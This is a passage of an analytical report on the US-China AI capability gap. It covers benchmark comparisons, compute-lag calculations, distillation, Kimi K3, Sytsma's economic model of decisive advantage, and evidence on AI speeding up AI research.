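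Most of the known errors make the gap look smaller than it is. Developers can train on public benchmark questions or similar ones, which raises scores more than general ability. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI committed to its own set of benchmarks in advance and included tests that developers had not seen. On one of these, which involves rewriting software in a different programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Public comparisons also leave out models that companies hold back, such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026.

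Some errors instead make Chinese and open models look weaker than they are. To keep their questions secret, people who run private benchmarks often test Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. UK AISI did not tune its tests to get the most out of open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is much harder to interpret because the reported figures cannot all measure the same thing. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Yet Stanford's AI Index had already put it at 2.7% in April, as Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article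 in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3% and called that the lowest on record.

The percentage gap between models also shrinks when a test gets too easy. On one mathematics contest in CAISI's set, GPT-5.5 scored 100% and V4 Pro 97%, but on a set of difficult hacking problems they scored 71% and 32%. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that technological leads do not last, citing the gap's fall from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Measures of the lead in months do not show it disappearing in that way.

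### How much time a compute lead should be worth

Suppose that both countries multiply the compute in their largest training runs by g each year, and that the leader always has R times as much as the follower. The follower reaches the leader's present level after T years, where g<sup>T</sup> = R. Taking logarithms,

T = ln R / ln g

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models is growing about 5 times a year, with a range of 4 to 6. With R = 10, T is 2.30 / 1.61 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months. T is 20 months at the low end of the growth range and 15 months at the high end. A gap of seven months corresponds to a compute ratio of only 5<sup>7/12</sup>, or about 2.6, so American labs have performed as if their compute advantage were two- or threefold.

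Better algorithms account for some of the difference. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 some 22 months earlier, on Epoch AI's estimates, and R1 scored about 14 points higher on the index. Merely matching GPT-4 had therefore become at least five times cheaper, which works out at about 2.5 times a year. If a follower learns every new method as soon as the leader does, each year of delay is worth a factor of 5 × 2.5 = 12.5, and the lag for R = 10 falls to

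ln 10 / ln 12.5 = 0.91 years, or about 11 months

If the follower gets each method only when it reaches the level at which the leader used it, the lag stays at 17 months. The speed at which methods spread therefore changes the lag by about six months. With a compute ratio of 7, which is closer to Epoch AI's latest national figures, instant sharing gives a lag of about nine months. This is near CAISI's result, but the match is partly luck because no country puts all its compute into one model.

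By the same formula, the lag stays constant if R does, and it lengthens if the leader increases its compute faster than the follower. If American training runs grew fivefold each year and Chinese ones fourfold, the lag would lengthen by less than two months a year. A slowdown in training growth would have a larger effect. Training compute cannot keep growing fivefold a year for long while the computing power of new chips grows only 2.5-fold. If training compute also grew 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold advantage would mean a lag of 30 months, though models would improve less in each of those months.

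### DeepSeek R1 and the spread of methods

DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025 persuaded many people that compute mattered less than they had thought. OpenAI had not published how it trained o1, the reasoning model that R1 roughly matched. DeepSeek found a working method, which has the model try many solutions and rewards the correct ones, and published it along with the model's weights. The shock wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026).

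DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations to train, according to Epoch AI. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released a month later, took nearly 90 times as many and scored about the same. But DeepSeek still needed good American chips. Lennart Heim writes in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that mistakes in the 2022 export controls let Nvidia sell China slightly modified chips, the A800 and H800, and that these enabled DeepSeek's rise. R1 therefore shows how much a company could do with a modest number of good chips, but little about how a Chinese company would do without them.

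Heim also predicted that China would probably match American models during 2025, but it did not. According to *How far behind are open models*, the gap was smallest around the time of DeepSeek's R1 and has grown since. R1 trailed OpenAI's best released model by about 3 index points. In December 2025, DeepSeek's V3.2 trailed Google's Gemini 3 Pro by more than 9 points and was only level with a Google model from the previous March.

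Reasoning models were new when R1 appeared, and nobody had used much compute to train them, so a clever team could catch up with little. American companies then scaled up the method, and the difference in compute began to matter again. If this is the general pattern, the capability gap should narrow after each new idea spreads and widen as the side with more compute scales it up. The gap has averaged 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14, which is consistent with that pattern but also with chance differences in when companies release their models.

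### Learning from the leader's answers

Distillation lets a follower copy results without knowing how the leader got them. The follower sends a stronger model many questions, collects its answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This costs much less than discovering good answers by trial and error. It is a standard technique, and companies often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

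The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. The online law journal Just Security describes campaigns disclosed in February 2026 that used fraudulent accounts and got around the American companies' defences. It says that outsiders can hardly measure how much ability a campaign transfers, and that the gain probably varies with the skill being copied. American companies have reason to make distillation sound decisive, because that presents their rivals' success as theft, while Chinese companies have reason to play it down. So there is good evidence that distillation happens on a large scale, but no reliable estimate of how many months of development it saves.

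A follower can distil a model only after the model exists, so distillation alone should help it approach the leader but not overtake it. This fits Epoch AI's index, where every model at the frontier from 2023 to 2025 was American. Distillation also needs compute, so tighter chip controls would make it harder.

### A country's compute is not one training run

The ratio between two countries' total compute may say little about their best models, because a single training run uses a small part of either total. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. An H100 chip can do about 10<sup>15</sup> a second at its peak, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. China had the equivalent of about 1.9 million H100s at the end of 2025, including smuggled ones. A tenth of them, working together, could have repeated the Grok 4 run in

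5 × 10<sup>26</sup> / (190,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 6.6 million seconds, or 11 weeks

In practice, China's AI chips belong to many different owners, and many of the chips are Huawei models that are poor at training. Even so, China's total supply is large enough for one very large training run.

Chinese companies had not been doing runs of that size. Moonshot, a Beijing company, used about 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations for Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is sixteen times as high. By the formula, a sixteenfold gap means a lag of almost 21 months, but K2 Thinking's score fell between those of American models from March and April 2025, seven or eight months earlier. So Chinese companies stayed close by getting more capability from each calculation, not by concentrating their chips on a few giant runs. They did this through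 better algorithms, distillation or both, and Epoch AI's figures cannot separate the two.

American compute is not concentrated in the frontier labs either. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier labs, but expects the top labs to take a much larger share within a few years. If they do, the leading American labs' advantage over the leading Chinese labs could grow even if the ratio of American to Chinese compute stays the same.

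### Kimi K3

A newer test is Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of websites and apps that users see. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, whose report on K3 was titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

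A broader ranking by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis placed K3 above GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but below Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 was about three months old and Fable 5 about one, so by this ranking K3 was between one and three months behind. Moonshot itself wrote that K3 trailed the two leading American models overall. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Moonshot's competitor Anthropic, suspected in *Import AI 465* that Moonshot had tuned K3 to benchmarks at some cost to its general ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that K3 was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and noted that its published scores came from running it at maximum effort.

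Government testers found Kimi K3 much further behind in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 real flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The best American models exploited 20 of the flaws on average to make the target computer run any code they chose, which is the most serious result, while K3 did this with none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models got to between 28 and 29. K3 did complete the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and it beat the best earlier open-weight model on both tests.

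The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for the difference. That would make sense, because the public versions of the American models have safeguards against helping with attacks, so a company collecting their answers to train its own model would see few working attacks. Mowshowitz thinks K3 is further behind in pre-training, the first stage and traditionally the one that uses the most compute, than in the later training that teaches a model to do particular tasks. Both observations suggest that a follower can copy some abilities quickly but must use compute to develop others.

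K3 is harder to dismiss than R1 because it came out after American companies had spent heavily on reasoning models. Its Chinese developer had far less compute but still came within a few months of those companies on most tests. The American companies kept a lead, though, and by late November Ahmed (2026) had reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might drop as much as nine months behind.

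### The falling cost of catching up

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), published in August 2026 by RAND, an American research organisation, gives a general account of why leads erode. It starts from the observation that reproducing a capability gets cheaper once somebody has demonstrated it, because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. In the paper's model, each actor compares the value it places on a capability with the cost of acquiring it, so more actors find the capability worth having as the cost falls. A government that wants to limit access then has more actors to watch, and may eventually be unable to sustain the cost of enforcement.

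Export controls make a capability more expensive to acquire, which delays access without preventing it. Suppose that a capability costs $1 billion to reproduce at first and that the cost falls by a factor of 2.5 each year. An actor willing to pay $100 million can afford it after ln 10 / ln 2.5 years, or about 30 months. A control that doubles the cost adds ln 2 / ln 2.5 years, or about nine months. To get another nine months, the government must double the cost again. Sytsma recommends using the time to build defences and to control the other inputs an actor needs to turn an AI capability into harm, since those inputs may stay scarce for longer.

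Sytsma writes about untrustworthy actors gaining dangerous capabilities, and China is not a typical case. Controls most affect actors that are only just willing to pay, but the Chinese government and China's largest companies would pay a great deal. Controls affect them mainly by limiting how many chips they can get at any price.

The framework still clarifies what "lasting" means. The United States can stay seven months ahead indefinitely, even if China gains each new capability seven months later. This gives a lasting advantage to anyone who needs the best model at any given moment, as a company selling to demanding customers might, but only a seven-month advantage to anyone who needs to be the only one with a certain capability. Abiri is right that individual advantages disappear quickly, but the leader keeps gaining new ones.

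### Heim's argument about deployment

Heim accepts that having more compute does little to stop a rival from building one good model, but argues that it lets a country run more copies. A country with less compute is like a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still make an excellent flagship product but cannot make many of them or try out many new designs. If AI systems are like remote employees, a country with ten times the compute can employ about ten times as many.

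This explains the puzzle well, and it doesn't depend on America having the better model. But it assumes that a Chinese AI worker needs as much compute as an American one of equal ability. Chinese models often look far cheaper. UK AISI found that hacking tasks cost $15.17 each with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which performed about as well. But when CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model of similar ability, the difference nearly disappeared. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Prices are an imperfect guide to compute, since companies can sell at a loss or with a large margin. This evidence suggests that Heim's factor of ten might be somewhat too high, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

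Other parts of the argument have held up less well. Heim expected China's limited compute to restrict how many of its companies could work at the frontier. Gul counts three American frontier companies and a changing group of dozens in China, although most of the Chinese companies are probably some way behind the leaders. Heim also thought China would have less influence abroad because it lacked the compute to supply AI services to the world. Open-weight models partly avoid that limit, since a company in Brazil or Germany can run Kimi K3 on chips it buys or rents, without using China's compute. Within China, the shortage still limits how much AI the economy can use, though how much power a country gains from using more AI is a separate question.

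### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Heim treats the gap between the best models as secondary, but Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) calls it the most important front in the competition and argues that it could become much wider. The paper relies on the familiar argument that labs need compute to run the experiments behind better algorithms, and adds that better models then help with the research. It attributes Chinese labs' ability to keep up to their talented staff, their use of smuggled or rented American chips, and their distillation of American models.

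The paper describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, the United States and its allies have tightened chip controls, acted against distillation and promoted American AI abroad. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. In the other, governments have left loopholes in the controls open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are a few months behind but cheaper and more widely used. China also puts them into its army and security services faster. Anthropic thinks action in 2026 could determine which version happens.

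Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends, which would hold back its Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American buyers. The paper also cites executives at Chinese AI companies who say a shortage of chips holds them back. Their statements are useful evidence because they come from Anthropic's competitors, although these executives also want to buy more chips.

The formula can be used to check Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with stricter controls, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If training compute grows 5 times a year, that ratio gives a lead of 18 months if new methods reach China only as fast as the capabilities do, and 11 months if the methods spread immediately. The lower half of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible. A lead of 24 months would require a compute ratio of at least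 25, slower growth in training compute, or American labs keeping their methods secret for longer than they have so far. Moonshot and DeepSeek have also made good use of algorithms with small training runs, so running more experiments does not guarantee a monopoly on ideas.

If compute compounds into better algorithms, the gap should already have been widening. Epoch AI's figures to the end of 2025 show it widening and narrowing at different times, and UK AISI measured a narrowing in hacking between 2025 and mid-2026. Anthropic can answer that distillation and rented chips have hidden the effect. That may be true, but then the record so far cannot confirm that compute compounds. The American restrictions on renting chips to Chinese firms, announced in November 2026, will close part of one loophole. If Anthropic is right and officials enforce the rule, Chinese models should fall further behind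 during 2027 and 2028, especially on private benchmarks. If the gap stays between four and eight months, rented chips were probably not what kept it small.

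## When a lead grows by itself

With a constant advantage in compute, a lead in capability stays about the same length. Premise 3 is that the lead widens by itself, and the economist Tobias Sytsma built a mathematical model to find out when it would in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026). The title refers to a state of competition in which economic feedback makes a lead grow until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance. The advantage is in income, and Sytsma leaves open whether a leader that rich could also dominate its rivals, as in Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

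### Four gaps and three feedbacks

The model has a leader and a follower, each of which can be a country or a group of allies. Four gaps between them matter:

- technology (x), how much a unit of work achieves with the technology each side has
- deployment (z), how much AI labour each economy puts to use
- hardware (h), the chips, data centres and electricity that run the AI
- income (y), output per person

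Sytsma measures the gaps in natural logarithms. If Δx is 0, the two sides are level. If it is 0.69, the leader's technology is twice as good, and if it is 1.39, four times as good. With Δx′ standing for the yearly change in Δx, the equations are

Δx′ = φ + λ<sub>x</sub>Δx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

Δz′ = ξ + ρΔx + λ<sub>z</sub>Δz − τ × (any amount by which Δz exceeds Δh)

Δh′ = ψ + μΔy + λ<sub>h</sub>Δh

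| Coefficient | In words | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λ<sub>x</sub> | How a technology gap affects its own growth: negative if the follower catches up, positive if better AI helps the leader build better AI still | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ<sub>z</sub> | How fast a deployment gap closes as the leader's market fills up and the follower adopts AI | −0.36 to −0.09 |
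| λ<sub>h</sub> | How fast a hardware gap closes as the follower builds | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use of AI improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income speeds up the building of hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

A λ<sub>x</sub> of −0.14 would halve a technology gap in about five years if nothing else affected it. The income gap follows from the other gaps, with Δy = Δx + Δz if hardware is plentiful and investment moves quickly to wherever it is most productive. Sytsma also models economies where investment takes years to respond, which mostly delays the growth of an income gap but does not prevent it.

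The head start lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. After that, the lead grows only if its own effects widen it faster than the follower catches up. Three feedbacks can make this happen. Better AI can speed up AI research, which makes λ<sub>x</sub> positive. Wider use can improve the technology, which then spreads further. And income from AI can pay for more hardware, which allows wider use and so improves the technology. A positive λ<sub>x</sub> widens the technology gap even without the other two feedbacks, doubling it every 2.8 years at a value of 0.25.

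### Deployment that improves the technology

A company whose AI works in thousands of factories sees mistakes that never come up in a laboratory and can use them to improve the next model. Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel. It can widen a gap even if the follower is catching up in both technology and deployment (λ<sub>x</sub> and λ<sub>z</sub> are both negative).

To find the threshold, leave hardware aside and start with a technology gap of Δx. The deployment gap settles at the level where the push from better technology equals the pull of catching up:

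ρΔx = −λ<sub>z</sub>Δz, so Δz = ρΔx / (−λ<sub>z</sub>)

Putting this into the technology equation gives

Δx′ = [λ<sub>x</sub> + βρ / (−λ<sub>z</sub>)] × Δx

The bracket is positive, and the gap grows, when

βρ > λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub>

Suppose that λ<sub>x</sub> is −0.15, λ<sub>z</sub> is −0.20 and ρ is 0.2. The right-hand side is 0.03, so β has to be more than 0.15. The gap's growth rate in the long run is

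½ × [λ<sub>x</sub> + λ<sub>z</sub> + √((λ<sub>x</sub> − λ<sub>z</sub>)² + 4βρ)]

| β | Growth rate of the gap per year | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −3.1% | Halves in about 22 years |
| 0.15 | 0 | Stays the same |
| 0.20 | 2.7% | Doubles in about 26 years |
| 0.50 | 14% | Doubles in about 5 years |
| 1.00 | 27% | Doubles in about 2.5 years |

Crossing the threshold can therefore make very little practical difference. At β = 0.2 the two sides are diverging, but a leader whose technology is 1.5 times as good as its rival's would need 26 years to double the gap. Because the gap is measured as a logarithm, doubling it would make the leader's technology 2.25 times as good. A government would have trouble telling a lead that grew this slowly from one that was slowly shrinking.

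Nobody has measured β or ρ, and Sytsma let both range from 0 to 1 because there was no evidence for a narrower range. Smaller competitors have matched OpenAI's models within months despite ChatGPT's enormous number of users, so the effect of deployment on technology has probably been modest so far. It could be larger for agents that learn from long and varied jobs.

### Income reinvested in hardware

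A leader cannot use more AI than its hardware can run. Once hardware is the limit, the deployment gap can grow only as fast as the hardware gap, and the income gap becomes Δx + Δh. The same reasoning as before then gives a different condition for the lead to grow:

βμ > λ<sub>x</sub>(λ<sub>h</sub> + μ)

If λ<sub>x</sub> = −0.15, λ<sub>h</sub> = −0.20 and μ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.0225 and β has to be above 0.45. If μ is instead 0.003, β has to be above 9.8, nearly ten times the top of its range. Sytsma's business-as-usual case sets μ at 0.003, which means an economy devotes about 0.3% of its output to AI infrastructure each year. The top of μ's range, 0.10, represents an effort on the scale of a major war. Even with β at the top of its range, 1, μ would have to be about 0.026, or 2.6% of output. So this loop needs both a lot of spending and technology that improves a good deal through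 use. It is also slow near the threshold. With μ at 0.05 and β at 0.9, twice the required value, the gap takes 11 years to double.

Sytsma concludes from this that a shortage of chips or electricity can protect the leader's position, even though it slows the leader down. This happens if the leader is also the side that can afford to build more supply.

The loop should be weaker between companies than between countries. A company with little income can buy chips by borrowing or selling shares against the profits it hopes to make. A poorer country can borrow too, but it would struggle to finance a whole economy's worth of data centres that way, and its rival is unlikely to lend to it.

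### Four thousand runs

Since most of the coefficients are unknown, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values, 500 for each combination of four lengths of head start and two speeds of investment. In about 40 to 60% of the runs, depending on the combination, the leader's income grew to at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's for 20 years to create a 100-fold gap.

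Between 16 and 38% of the runs diverged without getting that far. In these, the leader was on average only 30% richer after 20 years. In the remaining fifth or so, the two sides converged. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how many runs converged, as expected if the feedbacks determine whether the two sides diverge or converge and the head start affects only the starting point.

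Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λ<sub>x</sub>, meaning that better AI sped up the leader's AI research. In 80 of the other 82, the main cause was income reinvested in hardware. Only two runs reached that gap through the development flywheel alone, because growing deployment soon runs short of hardware. Sytsma's summary for a newsletter, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about 10 years with a positive λ<sub>x</sub> and 14.5 years without one. Both medians leave out runs that would have taken longer than 20 years, so they understate the typical time.

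### Why the share is not a probability

The 40 to 60% figure depends heavily on how Sytsma chose the coefficient values, although the summary presents it as a sign that decisive dynamics need no exceptional assumptions. Each run draws every coefficient at random from its range, with all values equally likely. The range for λ<sub>x</sub> is 0.80 wide and 0.50 of it lies above zero, so λ<sub>x</sub> is positive in about 62.5% of the runs.

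All of those runs diverge. Because λ<sub>z</sub> is always negative, a positive λ<sub>x</sub> makes λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub> negative, so βρ must exceed it. The same is true of the condition for hardware. At least five-eighths of the runs therefore diverge because of the range Sytsma chose for λ<sub>x</sub>. A range from −0.30 to 0.10 would have made λ<sub>x</sub> positive in only a quarter of them.

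The published counts allow a rough correction. About 2,500 runs had a positive λ<sub>x</sub>, and 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap. About 1,500 had a negative one, and between 5 and 6% of those did. Readers can put in their own estimate of the chance that λ<sub>x</sub> is positive and keep everything else as Sytsma has it:

| Chance that λ<sub>x</sub> is positive | Share of runs reaching a hundredfold gap |
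|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 30% | 27% |
| 62.5% (as in the simulations) | 51% |

Even these shares are not forecasts, because the other ranges are also mostly guesses. Sytsma says the results describe how the system behaves and do not predict incomes. They do show that, within this model, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether AI that improves AI research gives the leader a compounding advantage.

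### What a follower could do

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could still change the outcome after falling behind. He took the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap, returned each to the point where the leader was five times as rich, and let the follower respond with either denial or containment. Denial cuts the leader off from chips, materials and infrastructure, which slows both its research and its building. Containment keeps the leader's AI out of other markets through technical standards, purchasing rules and restrictions on suppliers.

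| Response at a fivefold gap | Hundredfold gap prevented, λ<sub>x</sub> positive | Hundredfold gap prevented, λ<sub>x</sub> negative |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

When capability reinforced itself, strong denial prevented about 25% of the extreme outcomes if the follower began early, about twice as many as when it began at a fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than strength, but the results support this less well when λ<sub>x</sub> is negative. In that case, strong denial worked about equally well across the earlier starting points, and at a fivefold gap, weak denial prevented only a third as many extreme outcomes as strong denial.

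The response does poorly when λ<sub>x</sub> is positive partly because it changes λ<sub>x</sub> so little. Strong denial lowers λ<sub>x</sub> by 0.06, for example from 0.25 to 0.19, and the gap keeps growing. A policy that stopped the leader from using AI in its research would be much more effective in the model, but it is hard to see how a follower could impose one. China's control of refined minerals gives it some means of denial against the United States, but these would mainly affect hardware.

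### What the model leaves out

Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace human labour. An AI worker can count as up to 16 human workers, because it works all 168 hours of the week instead of 40 and may be up to four times as efficient. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes the assumption of full replacement and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible if AI replaces people fairly easily, but less so if some essential work still needs them.

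The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose it is 0.5, which means that AI and human labour mostly depend on each other. If A is the amount of AI labour per person, Sytsma's formula for effective labour becomes A / (1 + A). An economy with as much AI labour as human labour has effective labour of 0.5, and the value approaches 1 as AI labour grows without limit. Deployment alone could therefore never put the leader more than a factor of two ahead of a follower with A = 1.

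The model also leaves out trade and third countries. A leader that sells AI services to the follower raises the follower's deployment, and a country without good models of its own can download open-weight ones. But trade could widen the gap too, for example by discouraging the follower from developing its own industry. Each run also gives one side a head start in technology, deployment and hardware together. The United States leads in models and chips, but Sytsma points out in the summary that China is good at deploying technology and building infrastructure on a large scale, and might gain an advantage that way without the best models.

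Catching up could become easier as a gap grows, since there is more to copy. Sytsma notes that the gap would then become very large but finite, instead of growing forever.

The model makes divergence look less likely than it should because it omits hardware's direct effect on technology. Labs need chips for experiments, but in the model hardware improves technology only by allowing wider use. Sytsma left out the direct effect because it is hard to separate from the others. Adding it would raise the effective value of β whenever hardware is scarce. With μ at 0.05, an added effect of 0.45 would bring the hardware loop to its threshold even if AI did not improve through use.

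### The software intelligence explosion

*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) traces the idea behind a positive λ<sub>x</sub> to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". In the current version of the argument, the explosion needs no new chips. AI systems take over AI research and find better algorithms. Those algorithms let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which then find further improvements.

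Whether a lab's progress speeds up depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose AI does all of a lab's research, and in six months it improves the software enough to double the useful work the lab's chips do. The lab then has twice as much research labour for the next doubling. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the next takes 4.5 months and the one after that takes 3.4. If each takes three times as much, the next takes nine months, and progress slows despite the extra labour.

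Sytsma's upper limit for λ<sub>x</sub> comes from this argument. He starts from estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that software progress now doubles effective compute about every six months, or 1.4 a year in logarithms, and that automating research could make it three to six times as fast. Sytsma takes a factor of four, which adds 3 × 1.4. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a gap after the follower has copied what it can:

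0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53, which he rounds to 0.5

No measurement supports the figure of a quarter. If a tenth remained, the limit would be 0.21. The units are also a problem, because the calculation gives the speed at which the leader pulls away, whereas λ<sub>x</sub> is a rate per unit of existing gap. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. A steady speed belongs in φ, the head start. A lab whose research became four times as fast and stayed at that speed could build up a huge lead, but the size of the lead would not make it grow faster.

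### Faster progress and a wider gap

Evidence that AI speeds up research is therefore not yet evidence that λ<sub>x</sub> is positive. Suppose that two labs have the same chips but one has better AI. Let s be the extra progress per year that one more point of capability brings, and d the share of the gap that the follower closes each year by copying. Then

λ<sub>x</sub> = s − d

If s is above zero, each lab accelerates by itself, but the gap between them grows only if s is greater than d. With d at 0.15 and the best models gaining 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, each extra point would have to make research about 1% faster, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. That is a modest requirement, but the follower's AI also speeds up the follower's research, and only the difference between the two labs affects the gap. The essay *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor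 of production* adds that self-improvement gives a compounding lead only if it is the fastest route to progress. A lab that learns more from the rest of its field than from its own AI gains little on competitors who learn from the same papers.

Past gaps between American and Chinese models show no evidence of a large positive λ<sub>x</sub>. At λ<sub>x</sub> = 0.5, a seven-month gap would have grown to 19 months in two years, and the gap did not grow that much between 2023 and 2025. But AI did much less of the research then.

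A lead can also grow in capability while staying the same in months. A follower seven months behind now trails by about 8 points. If automation made progress four times as fast and the follower automated seven months after the leader, it would still be seven months behind but would trail by about 33 points. Once both labs had automated, the capability gap would stop growing unless s was greater than d.

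### AI doing AI research in 2026

The most detailed figures from inside a lab come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research staff used 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked less in total than the people. OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

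These figures measure activity, and an agent's workday may achieve much less than a person's. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more compute than before. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of the agents' successes needed at least one human intervention. Agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest.

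An update in November showed that the agents' abilities are uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. OpenAI has a commercial interest in appearing close to automated research, but *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that its chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules on the same weekend as the September report. That makes it less likely that the report was only advertising.

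*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test by outside researchers, comes closer to measuring the quality of the work. It measures how well models choose experiments and learn from the results on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model proposed experiments, and a coding agent, the same one for every participant, ran them on a single H100 chip. The model had 40 hours of chip time to get the best result it could. At least two human experts worked on each problem under the same conditions, and the best expert's result set the standard. A model that reaches that result with half the chip time scores 2.

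Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' scores doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled every three months since. In the same runs, the quality of the final results, regardless of how much chip time they took, has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, so only the first measure looks like the start of an explosion. Models have rapidly become quicker at matching a good expert, but their progress beyond that point has been steadier.

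Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas, but found no component that was new to the literature in 540 submissions by models or in about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts' submissions contained none either, which weakens this as evidence against models as researchers. The problems may have rewarded skilful recombination of existing ideas. They were also easy to score, unlike most frontier research. When two models worked without seeing how their results would be scored, their efficiency fell by half or a little more, but this test covered only four problems, too few to be sure of the effect. The study did not test how well models choose which problem to work on, which is often the most valuable part of research.

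### Is the loop strong enough?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) combine such evidence in an economic model. They find that the feedbacks seem to be getting stronger but are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn report that for this, each extra point on Epoch AI's index would have to increase research effort by about 15%, while the estimate from current use is about 9%. If these figures are right, s is still negative, so a lab with fixed chips would slow down as its AI improved, and λ<sub>x</sub> would be negative even if nobody copied anything.

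That estimate counts only the extra research labour that better AI provides. If AI also chooses better experiments, each hour of chip time produces more. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate what this second effect would add if the trend in their test continued and applied to frontier research. With it included, the loop would sustain itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues think plausible for returns to better researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe both results as naive extrapolations.

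The calculation assumes that AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still pays human researchers, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of the plausible range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. The last stretch of automation therefore matters far more than the earlier ones. Research time follows a similar pattern. If agents do half of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at the old speed, the work as a whole goes only 1.8 times as fast.

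Several things could keep s low even with full automation. Ideas tend to get harder to find. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites the finding by economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research effort has risen across many industries while research productivity has fallen. Some work also has to happen in order. For example, a thousand AI researchers cannot learn from a training run until it has finished. An Epoch AI report by Phil Trammell, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), argues that such limits could delay a technological singularity even after AI has automated research.

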